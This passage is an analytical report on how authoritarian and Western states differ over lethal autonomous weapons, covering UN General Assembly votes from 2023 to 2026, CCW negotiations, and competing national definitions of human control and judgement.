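# How authoritarian and Western states differ on military AI and human control of weapons

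## The states, the weapons and the negotiating bodies

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, identify or select targets and attack without further human action. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade but still disagree about the exact definition, how much control people must keep over such weapons, and whether the weapons need their own treaty or the existing law of war is enough.

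The positions that states took at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 did not divide neatly between authoritarian governments resisting a treaty and Western ones pressing for it. The Singapore broadcaster CNA, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributed the failure to agree on binding rules to big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relayed a fuller account from The Guardian. In that account, Russia led the opposition and the United States hesitated to commit itself, while Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany argued for an agreement without legal force. China and Iran were among the states that supported a new binding protocol or were open to one. The account also places European and NATO states in general in this group, so Britain, France,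 Germany and Turkey appear on both sides. These governments may be open to a protocol in principle but unwilling to bind themselves now.

China's position is hard to read from its votes. In 2023 the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). China abstained, while Russia and India voted against it, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

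Whether the type of government explains any of this depends on which states count as authoritarian and which as Western.

### Authoritarian and Western states

This report defines "authoritarian" using the classification published each year by V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, based on ratings by country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four types by their condition at the end of 2025. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but the elections are not free and fair enough, or freedom of expression and association is too weak. In an electoral democracy, both the elections and these freedoms are adequate. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, as well as civil liberties and equality before the law.

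In this report, an authoritarian state is an autocracy of either type. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but some countries are so close to the line between the two that the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

"Western" here means 35 countries: the 27 members of the European Union, Britain, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Others would draw the list differently. It is based on political alignment and not on how countries are governed, because defining "Western" as "not authoritarian" would make any comparison between the groups circular. Only Hungary belongs to both groups. Turkey is a member of NATO but is not on the list.

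A second index, Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, shows how much depends on the choice of V-Dem. It scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100 and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. The scores appear to come from the 2026 edition of *Freedom in the World*, because Taiwan News (2026) quoted the same figures for Japan and Taiwan from that edition.

| State | Regime type at the end of 2025, from Nord and colleagues | Score and status, from Freedom House | On the Western list |
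|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | 81, Free | Yes |
| Britain | Electoral democracy | 92, Free | Yes |
| France | Liberal democracy | 89, Free | Yes |
| Germany | Liberal democracy | 95, Free | Yes |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 65, Partly Free | Yes |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | 96, Free | No |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 83, Free | No |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | 73, Free | No |
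| India | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free | No |
| Ukraine | Electoral autocracy | 51, Partly Free | No |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | 32, Not Free | No |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free | No |
| Iran | Electoral autocracy | 10, Not Free | No |
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | No |

Japan, South Korea and Israel are democracies outside the Western list, so they belong to neither group. India and Turkey count as authoritarian. The two indices agree on Turkey but not on India, which V-Dem puts in the same category as Russia, while Freedom House scores it fifty points higher than Russia and rates it Partly Free. Ukraine is similarly hard to classify. A claim about "authoritarian states" is therefore weak if it depends on whether India or Ukraine is counted.

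In 2025, Nord and colleagues moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, after it had held the higher status for more than fifty years. They still count it as a democracy, but drawing the line at liberal democracy instead would put the United States and Britain on the same side as Russia and China.

### Three military uses of AI

The disputes concern three different uses of artificial intelligence, and a government can take a different view of each.

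An autonomous weapon carries out the attack itself. Its sensors collect data, and it strikes when the data match a stored description of a target. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator decides on targets and force. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, because a simple sensor can be enough to trigger an attack. AI lets a weapon recognise more kinds of target, but it can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

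The standard example of an autonomous weapon is an armed drone that finds and strikes targets by itself. Activists cited by CNA say armed forces have already used such drones in a few conflict zones, though not widely. Outsiders can seldom confirm these cases because public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a given attack.

An AI decision-support system proposes targets or actions to a person, who decides whether to act. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI-based targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. That is an average of one target about every 86 seconds, but many officers work in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a single decision. The pace shows why critics of LAWS also worry about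 these systems. A person still makes each decision, but the software can supply proposals faster than people can examine them. A treaty confined to LAWS would not cover decision-support systems.

AI in nuclear command is a separate issue. States with nuclear weapons rely on systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders. AI could be used, for example, to sort satellite data for signs of a missile launch. This software would not fire weapons, but an error could persuade a leader that an attack was under way.

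### In the loop and on the loop

With a human *in* the loop, a weapon system cannot strike until a person approves that particular attack. With a human *on* the loop, the system strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can intervene after activation, people commonly say the human is *out of* the loop.

The phrases apply to a weapon's decision to use force, and many of its other functions can be automatic. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна reports in *Росія не зняла заперечень* that manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while a person still decides whether to strike, which would keep a human in the loop. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself, while an officer watches and can stop it, has a human on the loop. It would count as an autonomous weapon under the definition above, because it can fire without the officer's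 approval.

Neither phrase describes the quality of the human's judgement. An officer who approves hundreds of proposals a day, with a few seconds for each, is still in the loop. A supervisor is still on the loop even if jamming could cut the link to the weapon or the engagement is over before a person can react. Governments that say they keep "a human in the loop" may therefore mean quite different things.

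### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every weapon, including autonomous ones. Three of its rules matter most here, and a drone that hunts for army trucks near a village can illustrate them.

*Distinction* means that attackers must tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at combatants and military objects. A drone may strike an army truck but not a farmer's truck of the same shape.

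*Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Striking an army truck may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful when the truck is beside a full bus. There is no fixed ratio, so somebody has to weigh the military advantage of destroying the truck at that moment against the expected harm to the people around it.

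*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the danger, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

Autonomy makes all three rules harder to apply because a commander who launches the drone makes the legal judgement before knowing exactly what it will attack or who will be nearby. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, has warned that these weapons make compliance harder because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and asks who would answer for a wrong one. Governments that oppose a treaty reply, correctly, that the existing rules already forbid any attack that breaks them, whatever the weapon. Their reply leaves open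 what a commander must know about a weapon, and what limits he must place on it, before he can lawfully let it choose targets.

### What each forum can do

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It does this through separate protocols, and the existing ones cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons and related problems. A protocol is binding on the states that accept it, which makes the CCW legally the strongest of the forums. It is also the easiest to obstruct, because its 128 parties decide by consensus and a single objection can stop a proposal that all the others support.

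Two CCW bodies matter for LAWS. The Review Conference meets every five years and can open negotiations on a new protocol. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged it to do so in November 2026. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the preparatory work. Its task for 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, was to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States could therefore agree on the content of possible rules without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding. The group adopted a set of elements, the Elements text, in September 2026. The Review Conference then gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend a legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*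 (2026).

In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, all 193 member states have a vote and none has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions and forwards those it approves to the full Assembly for adoption. The resolutions do not bind states. In 2025 the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, although the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

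The Assembly can commission reports, convene talks and open treaty negotiations outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots has proposed such negotiations in case the CCW fails to reach consensus. No single state could block the resulting treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the powers with the most advanced weapons could stay out.

Two other arrangements produce voluntary commitments. One is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and each ends with a text that governments may endorse but cannot veto.

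The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, also relies on endorsement. It covers military AI in general, and its measures include legal review, testing, personnel training and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each government judges its own compliance. The United States could therefore sponsor the declaration and still resist a binding treaty on LAWS in 2026 without contradicting itself.

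## How states vote and sign, and whether regime type predicts it

Austria and a changing group of co-sponsors have put a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to a vote in the UN General Assembly every year since 2023. These votes cover far more governments than any other record of opinion on the subject.

The First Committee votes on each resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly (the plenary) votes some weeks later. The same states can vote both times, but the totals differ because some delegations are absent and a few change their votes.

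### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The committee vote totals below come from the United Nations for 2023 and from two Stop Killer Robots reports for the next two years, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The plenary totals for 2023 and 2024 come from the UN General Assembly's official roll calls, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023 and 2024), and those for 2025 come from the United Nations.

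| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 (October) | Not yet held in late November |

Votes for the resolution fell from 164 to 152 in 2023, when 26 states did not vote in the plenary, compared with nine the year after. The fall therefore does not mean that twelve governments turned against the resolution.

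The 2026 vote took place in the First Committee, although Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a decision of the General Assembly. The article reported 163 states in favour and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against. Nine states, including China, reportedly abstained. The plenary normally considers the First Committee's resolutions together in December, and UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* gave early December as the expected date for another text from the same session.

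The next table shows how ten governments voted.

| State | 2023 plenary | 2024 plenary | 2025 plenary | 2026 First Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | For | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
| India | Against | Abstained | For or absent | Not against |
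| Iran | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
| Britain | For | For | For or absent | Not against |
| France | For | For | For or absent | Not against |
| Germany | For | For | For or absent | Not against |
| Ukraine | For | Abstained | For or absent | Not against |

The last two columns have gaps because the UN's 2025 summary lists only the states that opposed or abstained, while the 2026 reports list the opponents and few others. Britain, France and Ukraine are not on the 2025 list but voted on other resolutions at the same meeting that December, so they almost certainly voted for this one.

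A vote in favour also meant something different each year. The 2023 resolution asked for a report on states' views. The 2024 one set up two days of consultations in New York, open to all UN members. The 2025 one no longer provided for further consultations and called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text, as Hürriyet Daily News describes it, called for negotiations on rules. None of the four resolutions opened treaty talks. Stop Killer Robots complained in 2024 that a few heavily armed states had forced the sponsors to narrow the resolution.

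Governments could therefore vote for these texts without wanting a treaty, as the American and Russian statements of 2023 show. Russia's representative said the resolution would undermine the GGE by moving the subject elsewhere, and Russia then voted against it. The American representative also opposed any parallel process that might weaken the GGE, but the United States voted for the resolution.

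Sponsorship is a better sign of commitment than a vote. The UN General Assembly's draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists only six of the 35 Western states as sponsors: Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Malta, New Zealand and Switzerland. It also lists Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela, but not Britain, France or Germany.

### When the United States moved to opposition

The United States voted for the resolution on 2 December 2024 and against it on 1 December 2025. It probably changed sides in the First Committee vote on 6 November 2025. The published totals for that vote include five states against but not their names. However, the United States opposed a separate resolution on military AI in the same committee session, after supporting its predecessor in 2024.

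That separate resolution, from the Netherlands and South Korea, arranged informal talks about military AI in general. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* that the United States opposed it because it feared the resolution would lead towards a global regime with central control over a critical technology and over American troops. The United States also said that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation. These reasons apply just as well to the resolution on LAWS.

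Bjertén and Varella connect the new US voting record with the change of president. The United States also forced votes on texts that had previously passed by consensus, including resolutions on an arms race in outer space, on disarmament and development, and on environmental standards in arms control agreements. It voted against all three. The scale of the change suggests that the vote on LAWS reflected a general hostility to UN disarmament resolutions as much as any new judgement about the weapons.

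Regime type poorly explains when the United States joined the opponents. V-Dem downgraded it from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, but this put it in the same category as Britain, which did not join them.

The resolution on military AI also divided states unexpectedly. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the committee result as 166 to 5, while Bjertén and Varella give 163 to 5. In the plenary, according to the United Nations, 167 states voted for it and the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. China neither opposed it nor abstained. It very probably voted in favour, since it took part in the LAWS vote at the same meeting and 177 states voted on each text. On military AI in general, China therefore appears to have sided with most of Europe, while the United States sided with Russia and North Korea.

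The United States and China stopped endorsing the REAIM summit texts at different times. Both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the summit's document and China did not. Neither endorsed the text of the 2026 summit. The United States had already objected at the UN to international management of military AI, and that objection would also apply to REAIM texts, even though they are voluntary. China was a closed autocracy throughout, so its regime type cannot explain why it endorsed the first text and not the next two. Russia's absence from the lists of endorsers is weak evidence of its views, because the organisers did not invite it to the first two summits.

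### Do authoritarian and Western states vote as groups?

If regime type predicted these votes, authoritarian states would tend to vote alike, and so would Western states. The table below compares the 35 Western states with the 92 states that V-Dem classes as autocracies. Its last three rows give the chance that two states picked at random cast the same vote. The chance for any two voting states is the baseline, because the resolution is so popular that even two states with nothing in common would usually both support it.

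| Plenary vote | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western states that voted against or abstained | 0 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 2 of 35 |
| Other states that voted against or abstained | 15 of 132 | 13 of 149 | 11 of 142 |
| Chance that two Western states voted alike | 100% | 75% | 89% |
| Chance that two autocracies voted alike | 61–73% | 72–78% | 76–82% |
| Chance that any two states voted alike | 83% | 82% | 86% |

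The 2025 figures assume every Western state was present. The figures for autocracies are ranges because some autocracies were absent and V-Dem also rates a few territories that have no UN seat.

Autocracies were less united than the UN membership as a whole in all three years. Western states were unanimous in 2023, but in 2024 two Western states picked at random were less likely to agree than two picked from the whole Assembly. That year, 14 per cent of Western governments withheld support, compared with 9 per cent of all other governments.

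Regime type helps predict which states opposed the resolution or abstained. Autocracies make up about half of all countries, but they accounted for fourteen of the fifteen such states in 2023 (the exception was Israel), at most twelve of eighteen in 2024, and nine of thirteen in 2025. Most autocracies still supported the resolution. More than sixty voted in favour in 2024, even if every absent state is counted as an autocracy. In 2026, three of the five opponents were autocracies (Russia, Belarus and North Korea), close to the share expected by chance.

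Russia opposed the resolution in all three plenaries and China abstained each time, although they are the two states most people have in mind when they speak of an authoritarian bloc. Since 2025 the United States has opposed it too. Russia's military allies Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan voted for the resolution in both 2023 and 2024. So did Egypt, whose representative told the committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people. Mali, which opposed the resolution in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates, which abstained that year, both supported it in 2024.

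The Western exceptions, apart from the United States, are all in eastern Europe. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania supported the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024, and Poland abstained again in 2025. Hungary, the only autocracy on the Western list, voted in favour in 2023 and 2024.

The division by regime type is clearer among the fourteen states classified in the previous section, seven democracies and seven autocracies. In 2023, six of the democracies voted for the resolution, but only two of the autocracies, Hungary and Ukraine, did. In 2024, six democracies and one autocracy voted for it. In 2025, the numbers were at most five democracies and three autocracies, because the United States had changed sides while India and Ukraine no longer abstained. These fourteen states feature heavily in the dispute, and most have large armed forces or are at war, so they are not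 a random sample. Comparing only such states makes the authoritarian group look much more hostile to the resolution than the roll call of all members does.

Some of the authoritarian opposition may have more to do with human rights than with weapons. In 2023 the First Committee voted separately on several paragraphs of the resolution. One paragraph noted a Human Rights Council resolution on new military technology. Belarus, North Korea, India, Mali and Russia voted to remove it, and China, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Niger, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey abstained. Twelve of these thirteen states are autocracies. Iran's stated reasons for abstaining on the whole resolution included its mention of human rights and its lack of a clear definition of the weapons. But no state voted against the paragraph that asked the Secretary-General for a report, the main practical step in the text. Only India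 opposed the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons.

### Distrust of soldiers as an explanation

One theory holds that autocrats have more reason than elected leaders to want autonomous weapons because they fear their own armies. An autocrat cannot be voted out, so his officers may threaten him more than the public does. To protect himself, he may promote loyal officers over able ones, divide the chain of command and discourage initiative. These measures make a coup harder but weaken the army against a foreign enemy. Autonomous weapons seem to avoid this trade-off, because they do not desert, mutiny or refuse to fire on a crowd, and a small group at the centre can set their instructions. An autocrat would then have more to lose than an elected leader from a rule requiring human control over each use of force.

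The theory is plausible, but there are good objections to it. Autonomous weapons concentrate the need for trust in the programmers, technicians and officers who control them, any of whom could turn the weapons against the ruler. An autocrat who is anxious about control might also dislike a weapon that picks targets without human approval. Elected leaders also have a strong reason to replace soldiers with machines, since voters punish them for casualties.

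Governments with recent experience of coups did not consistently oppose the resolution, although they should be among the most resistant if fear of the army shaped these votes. Mali and Niger were both under military rule in 2023. That year Mali voted against the resolution, while Niger opposed it in committee and abstained in the plenary, but both supported it in 2024. Burkina Faso, Chad, Gabon and Sudan, where soldiers had also recently taken power, voted in favour in both years.

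This counts against the theory, though not heavily. None of these governments is likely to build advanced autonomous weapons soon, so they give up little by supporting a non-binding resolution. The theory is about what rulers buy and how they organise their forces, and a UN vote is weak evidence of either. It could still be true of China or Russia, but their votes do not show that it is, because both have other reasons to avoid restrictions.

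### Military capability, war and alignment

The most obvious of those reasons is military capability. States that have the technology do not want rules that limit its use, which is how Hürriyet Daily News explains the resistance in Geneva. Unlike regime type, capability explains why the United States and Israel are among the opponents alongside Russia, and why dozens of poorer autocracies support the resolution. North Korea, another opponent, announced an AI-enabled torpedo system the week before the Geneva conference.

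Human Rights Watch (2024) provides some evidence for this explanation. Of the fifteen states that opposed the resolution or abstained in the 2023 plenary, it names China, India, Iran, Israel and Turkey as heavy investors in military AI. But a fair test would also count the heavy investors that voted in favour, which in 2023 included the United States. Britain, France and South Korea, which all have substantial arms industries, also voted in favour. Nicaragua abstained in 2024 and 2025, though it is not regarded as a leader in military AI.

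War is a related explanation, since a government that depends on these systems in combat has an immediate reason to resist limits. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) describes the extent of this dependence. In the Russia-Ukraine war, AI guides many drones over the last 500 metres of their approach. Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. In Sudan, drones, some of them semi-autonomous, caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026.

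The governments fighting these wars vote differently on the resolution. Russia and Israel oppose it, but Sudan supported it in 2023 and 2024. Ukraine abstained in 2024. At Geneva in November 2026, however, it was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026). A country under attack may want AI-guided weapons and still see an advantage in rules that would also bind the attacker.

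Fear of Russia might explain why Ukraine and five eastern members of the EU all moved from support to abstention in 2024. Five of the six border Russia, and the sixth, Romania, borders Ukraine. Similar fears were weakening other limits on weapons in the region. Bjertén and Varella report that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland began to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing defence needs and Russia's war, and that Ukraine decided to suspend its obligations under it.

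This explanation does not fit every vote either. Finland shares a long border with Russia but voted for the LAWS resolution in 2024. In 2025 Poland was the only one of the six that still abstained, although the war continued. The wording of the resolution may have mattered more. The 2024 text took the discussion to New York, outside the CCW, while the 2025 text required no more meetings there, so governments that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva had less to object to.

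Diplomatic alignment probably explains some of the remaining votes. Argentina supported the LAWS resolution in 2023 and 2024 but abstained in 2025, when the United States changed sides. Israel moved from abstention to opposition that same year. On the day of the 2025 vote, in December, Argentina, Israel and the United States were also the only states to vote against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Belarus, which depends heavily on Russia, opposed the LAWS resolution every time Russia did.

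No statistical method could reliably separate these causes from the votes alone, because between thirteen and eighteen states withheld support in each plenary, and several of them are at once authoritarian, well armed, at war and close to another dissenter. Changes over time are more informative, because a state's regime type and arsenal usually change slowly. The United States, Israel, India, Ukraine, Argentina and the Baltic states all changed their votes within two years, which suggests that the wording of the resolution and the policies of particular governments affected how they voted.

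## What governments mean by human control

A rule on LAWS applies only to the weapons its definition covers. A government that wants to keep a particular weapon can oppose the rule, or accept it and argue for a definition that excludes the weapon.

Suppose an army launches a munition that can search a set area for 30 minutes. When its sensor finds a vehicle that matches a stored profile, the munition dives and explodes. Nobody has chosen that particular vehicle, but an operator can recall the munition until it strikes. Its software does not learn in flight. At the Geneva talks on 31 August, Pakistan's delegate called a similar weapon, one that searches a wide area for a long time, the "paradigm case" behind the whole negotiation (United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

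A government can agree that the munition is a LAWS and still want to use it, because the definition does not decide whether a rule should forbid it. France and Pakistan both stressed at that meeting that the definition only sets the subject of the rules.

### The working definition of September 2026

The GGE adopted the Elements text by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations (2026). Its working definition, which negotiators call a characterisation, covers a combination of weapons and other components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by the human operating it. A system still qualifies if people designed or programmed its set of potential targets. It does not qualify if the people planning or carrying out the attack chose the specific target or "specific group of targets" themselves. (The UN's transcripts of the talks are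 automatic and unofficial, so single words in quotations from them may be wrong.)

Whether a weapon meets the definition can depend on how the word *specific* is read. A commander who orders an attack on "tanks" has in one sense chosen a specific group of targets, and the ICRC warned that this reading would exclude weapons that pick their own tanks. On the last day of the session, the Chair read an interpretation into the record, which a second United Nations transcript preserves. It says that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the system makes its own choice. The munition is therefore a LAWS. If the operator had sent the same munition against one column of vehicles already seen on a road, that attack would seem to fall outside the definition.

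This is hard to reconcile with another of the Chair's statements, that the definition depends on what a system can do, because the same munition can carry out both kinds of attack. Norway had already said that the relation between the two sentences was not entirely clear, and it was content to leave this "constructive ambiguity" to later talks.

Brazil saw a different gap in the definition. A munition aimed at one known vehicle might spend hours or days searching for it while the surroundings change, and by then the operator would know little more about the strike than if the weapon had picked the target. Brazil proposed, with Switzerland's support, that the definition exclude a system only if people had also chosen the time and circumstances of the engagement.

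The word *identify* in the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) caused trouble throughout 2025. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that some delegations seemed to take it to mean developing a target profile, while others took it to mean recognising an object that fits one. On the first reading, a munition would fall outside the definition if people had written its target profile. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) addressed this by adding that a system can be a LAWS even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers still doubted the addition was enough.

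States have argued for a decade over whether to keep the word *lethal* in "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Varella reports that those that want to keep it include China, Russia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland are among those that consider it unnecessary, because IHL does not sort weapons by whether they kill. Varella, who coordinates a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty, says the first group contains the most heavily militarised states and their allies. She suspects some of them of trying to delay negotiations or narrow a future instrument. She is right about who is in the group, but the motive is hard to prove. The group includes both authoritarian states and democracies, so regime type would not have predicted its membership. The September definition applies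 even when a LAWS only injures people or destroys objects.

### China's five features

China's first position was broad. In 2016, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, it supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the one that bans blinding lasers, and warned that such weapons could not effectively tell soldiers from civilians. In April 2018 it submitted a much narrower description, which Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes. A LAWS had five features:

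1. Lethality.
2. Autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control at any point while the device carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the device has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its environment and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

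Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. The same five features now described only the unacceptable weapons, and the legal ban that China suggested would apply to systems that have all five. The paper defined LAWS as a whole more broadly, as weapons platforms with a lethal payload and "autonomous killing capabilities".

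Under China's proposal, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must be "always under human control". China explained that this means the weapon is reliable and manageable, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each country would decide on its own measures for meeting the requirement, so there would be no common test of whether a weapon is under human control.

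China argued for such a narrow ban on the grounds that autonomy at some stages of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate. An armed force might, for example, automate the search for a target but keep people in charge of the decision to strike. On this argument, a general prohibition would weaken legitimate defence and hamper peaceful uses of the same technology. This is a fair objection to a ban on all autonomy in weapons, but it does not explain why a weapon that nobody can stop, and that kills regardless of target, should be prohibited only if it can also learn.

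China's later statements mostly concern timing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), from October, supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states have agreed on a working definition and the scope of regulation. China's *Working paper* (2025), from the following month, calls for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns and contains no new definition.

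On 31 August 2026, China asked the GGE to delete the sentence that allows a system to count as a LAWS even if humans programmed its targets, because the sentence might bring ordinary missiles into the definition. China also wanted the definition to state that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Norway objected that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect and not specifically to kill, so a definition based on design would cover only anti-personnel systems. It added that design intent is very hard to prove.

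### Russia and existing law

Russia rejects a separate international standard for human control, but not the idea itself. On 31 August 2026 it called the Chair's draft, which provided for human judgement and control, "a very good foundation", and four days later it let the Elements text pass.

Russia gave its reasons in November 2024, when it voted against the General Assembly's resolution on LAWS. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) argues that IHL already applies fully to these weapons and needs no modernising or adapting, and that states should address concerns about LAWS by carrying out the existing rules in good faith. A new duty of human control would be the kind of adaptation Russia opposes, and it would give other governments a standard for judging how Russian forces use their weapons.

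Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can be far more effective than human operators and can reduce errors. If so, requiring more human involvement might sometimes cause the mistakes it is supposed to prevent. That depends on the weapon and the surroundings, and Russia cited no tests or combat data to support the argument. The existing law that Russia appeals to is too general for an officer to determine from it whether 30 minutes is too long for a munition to search alone, or how large the search area may be.

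Russia's own definition would also be difficult to apply. In August it asked to add that a LAWS engages a target "causing death to a person", because otherwise the text would cover attacks that damage only infrastructure. Norway replied that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until after it had been fired. Russia would define LAWS more widely than Israel in one respect, by including systems whose sensors, command elements and warheads sit in separate units. Israel would count only components that are integral to the weapon, to exclude outside sources of information.

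### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal rule of its Department of Defense. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the United States refused to accept "human control" at the GGE's March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected the proposed wording as too weak to protect civilians.

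A person exercises judgement when deciding to use force, and can finish doing so before launch, whereas control suggests a continuing hold over the weapon. An officer who studies the area, sets the 30 minutes and launches the munition has exercised judgement even if jamming cuts the link a moment later, but it is doubtful that he still has control. A state that expects to fight under heavy jamming therefore has good reason to prefer the word "judgement". "Good faith" lowers the requirement further, because an officer who is honestly mistaken about what the munition will attack can still meet it.

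Some delegations also opposed "human control" in March on legal grounds, because the concept does not appear in existing IHL. A government that thinks current law is enough will not want a text that seems to add to it. Pakistan replied that states should judge a safeguard by whether it addresses the problems of this century, not by whether its wording is old.

Varella connects the American position with a dispute between the Department of Defense, now also known as the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic. The department had pressed Anthropic to relax its terms of use, which forbid fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The timing suggests a connection, but the American preference for "judgment" is older than the dispute. The department's agreement with another company, OpenAI, reportedly rules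 out using its system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The United States seems to accept the phrase "human control" when its own law and policy decide what it requires.

The United States was fairly flexible on the definition itself. In August it asked to add the words "with lethal force", but it agreed that a system remains a LAWS when people have set the criteria it uses to pick targets. China wanted to delete the sentence saying so.

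### Britain, France, Germany and Turkey

Britain accepts both "judgement" and "control" but uses them for different things. It told the GGE in August that humans, never systems, exercise judgement, and that states put measures of control in place over their systems. It therefore favoured the wording "control and human judgment". "Human" describes only judgement in this wording, whereas it describes both nouns in the more usual "human judgement and control". Britain's version leaves room for control by technical limits, such as a timer or a boundary set in the software. Britain has long thought of control as spread over many stages. Reaching Critical Will, the programme that Varella coordinates, lists the subject of Britain's 2018 working paper as "human control over weapon development and targeting cycles". The American and French papers of that year have "human-machine interaction" in their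 titles.

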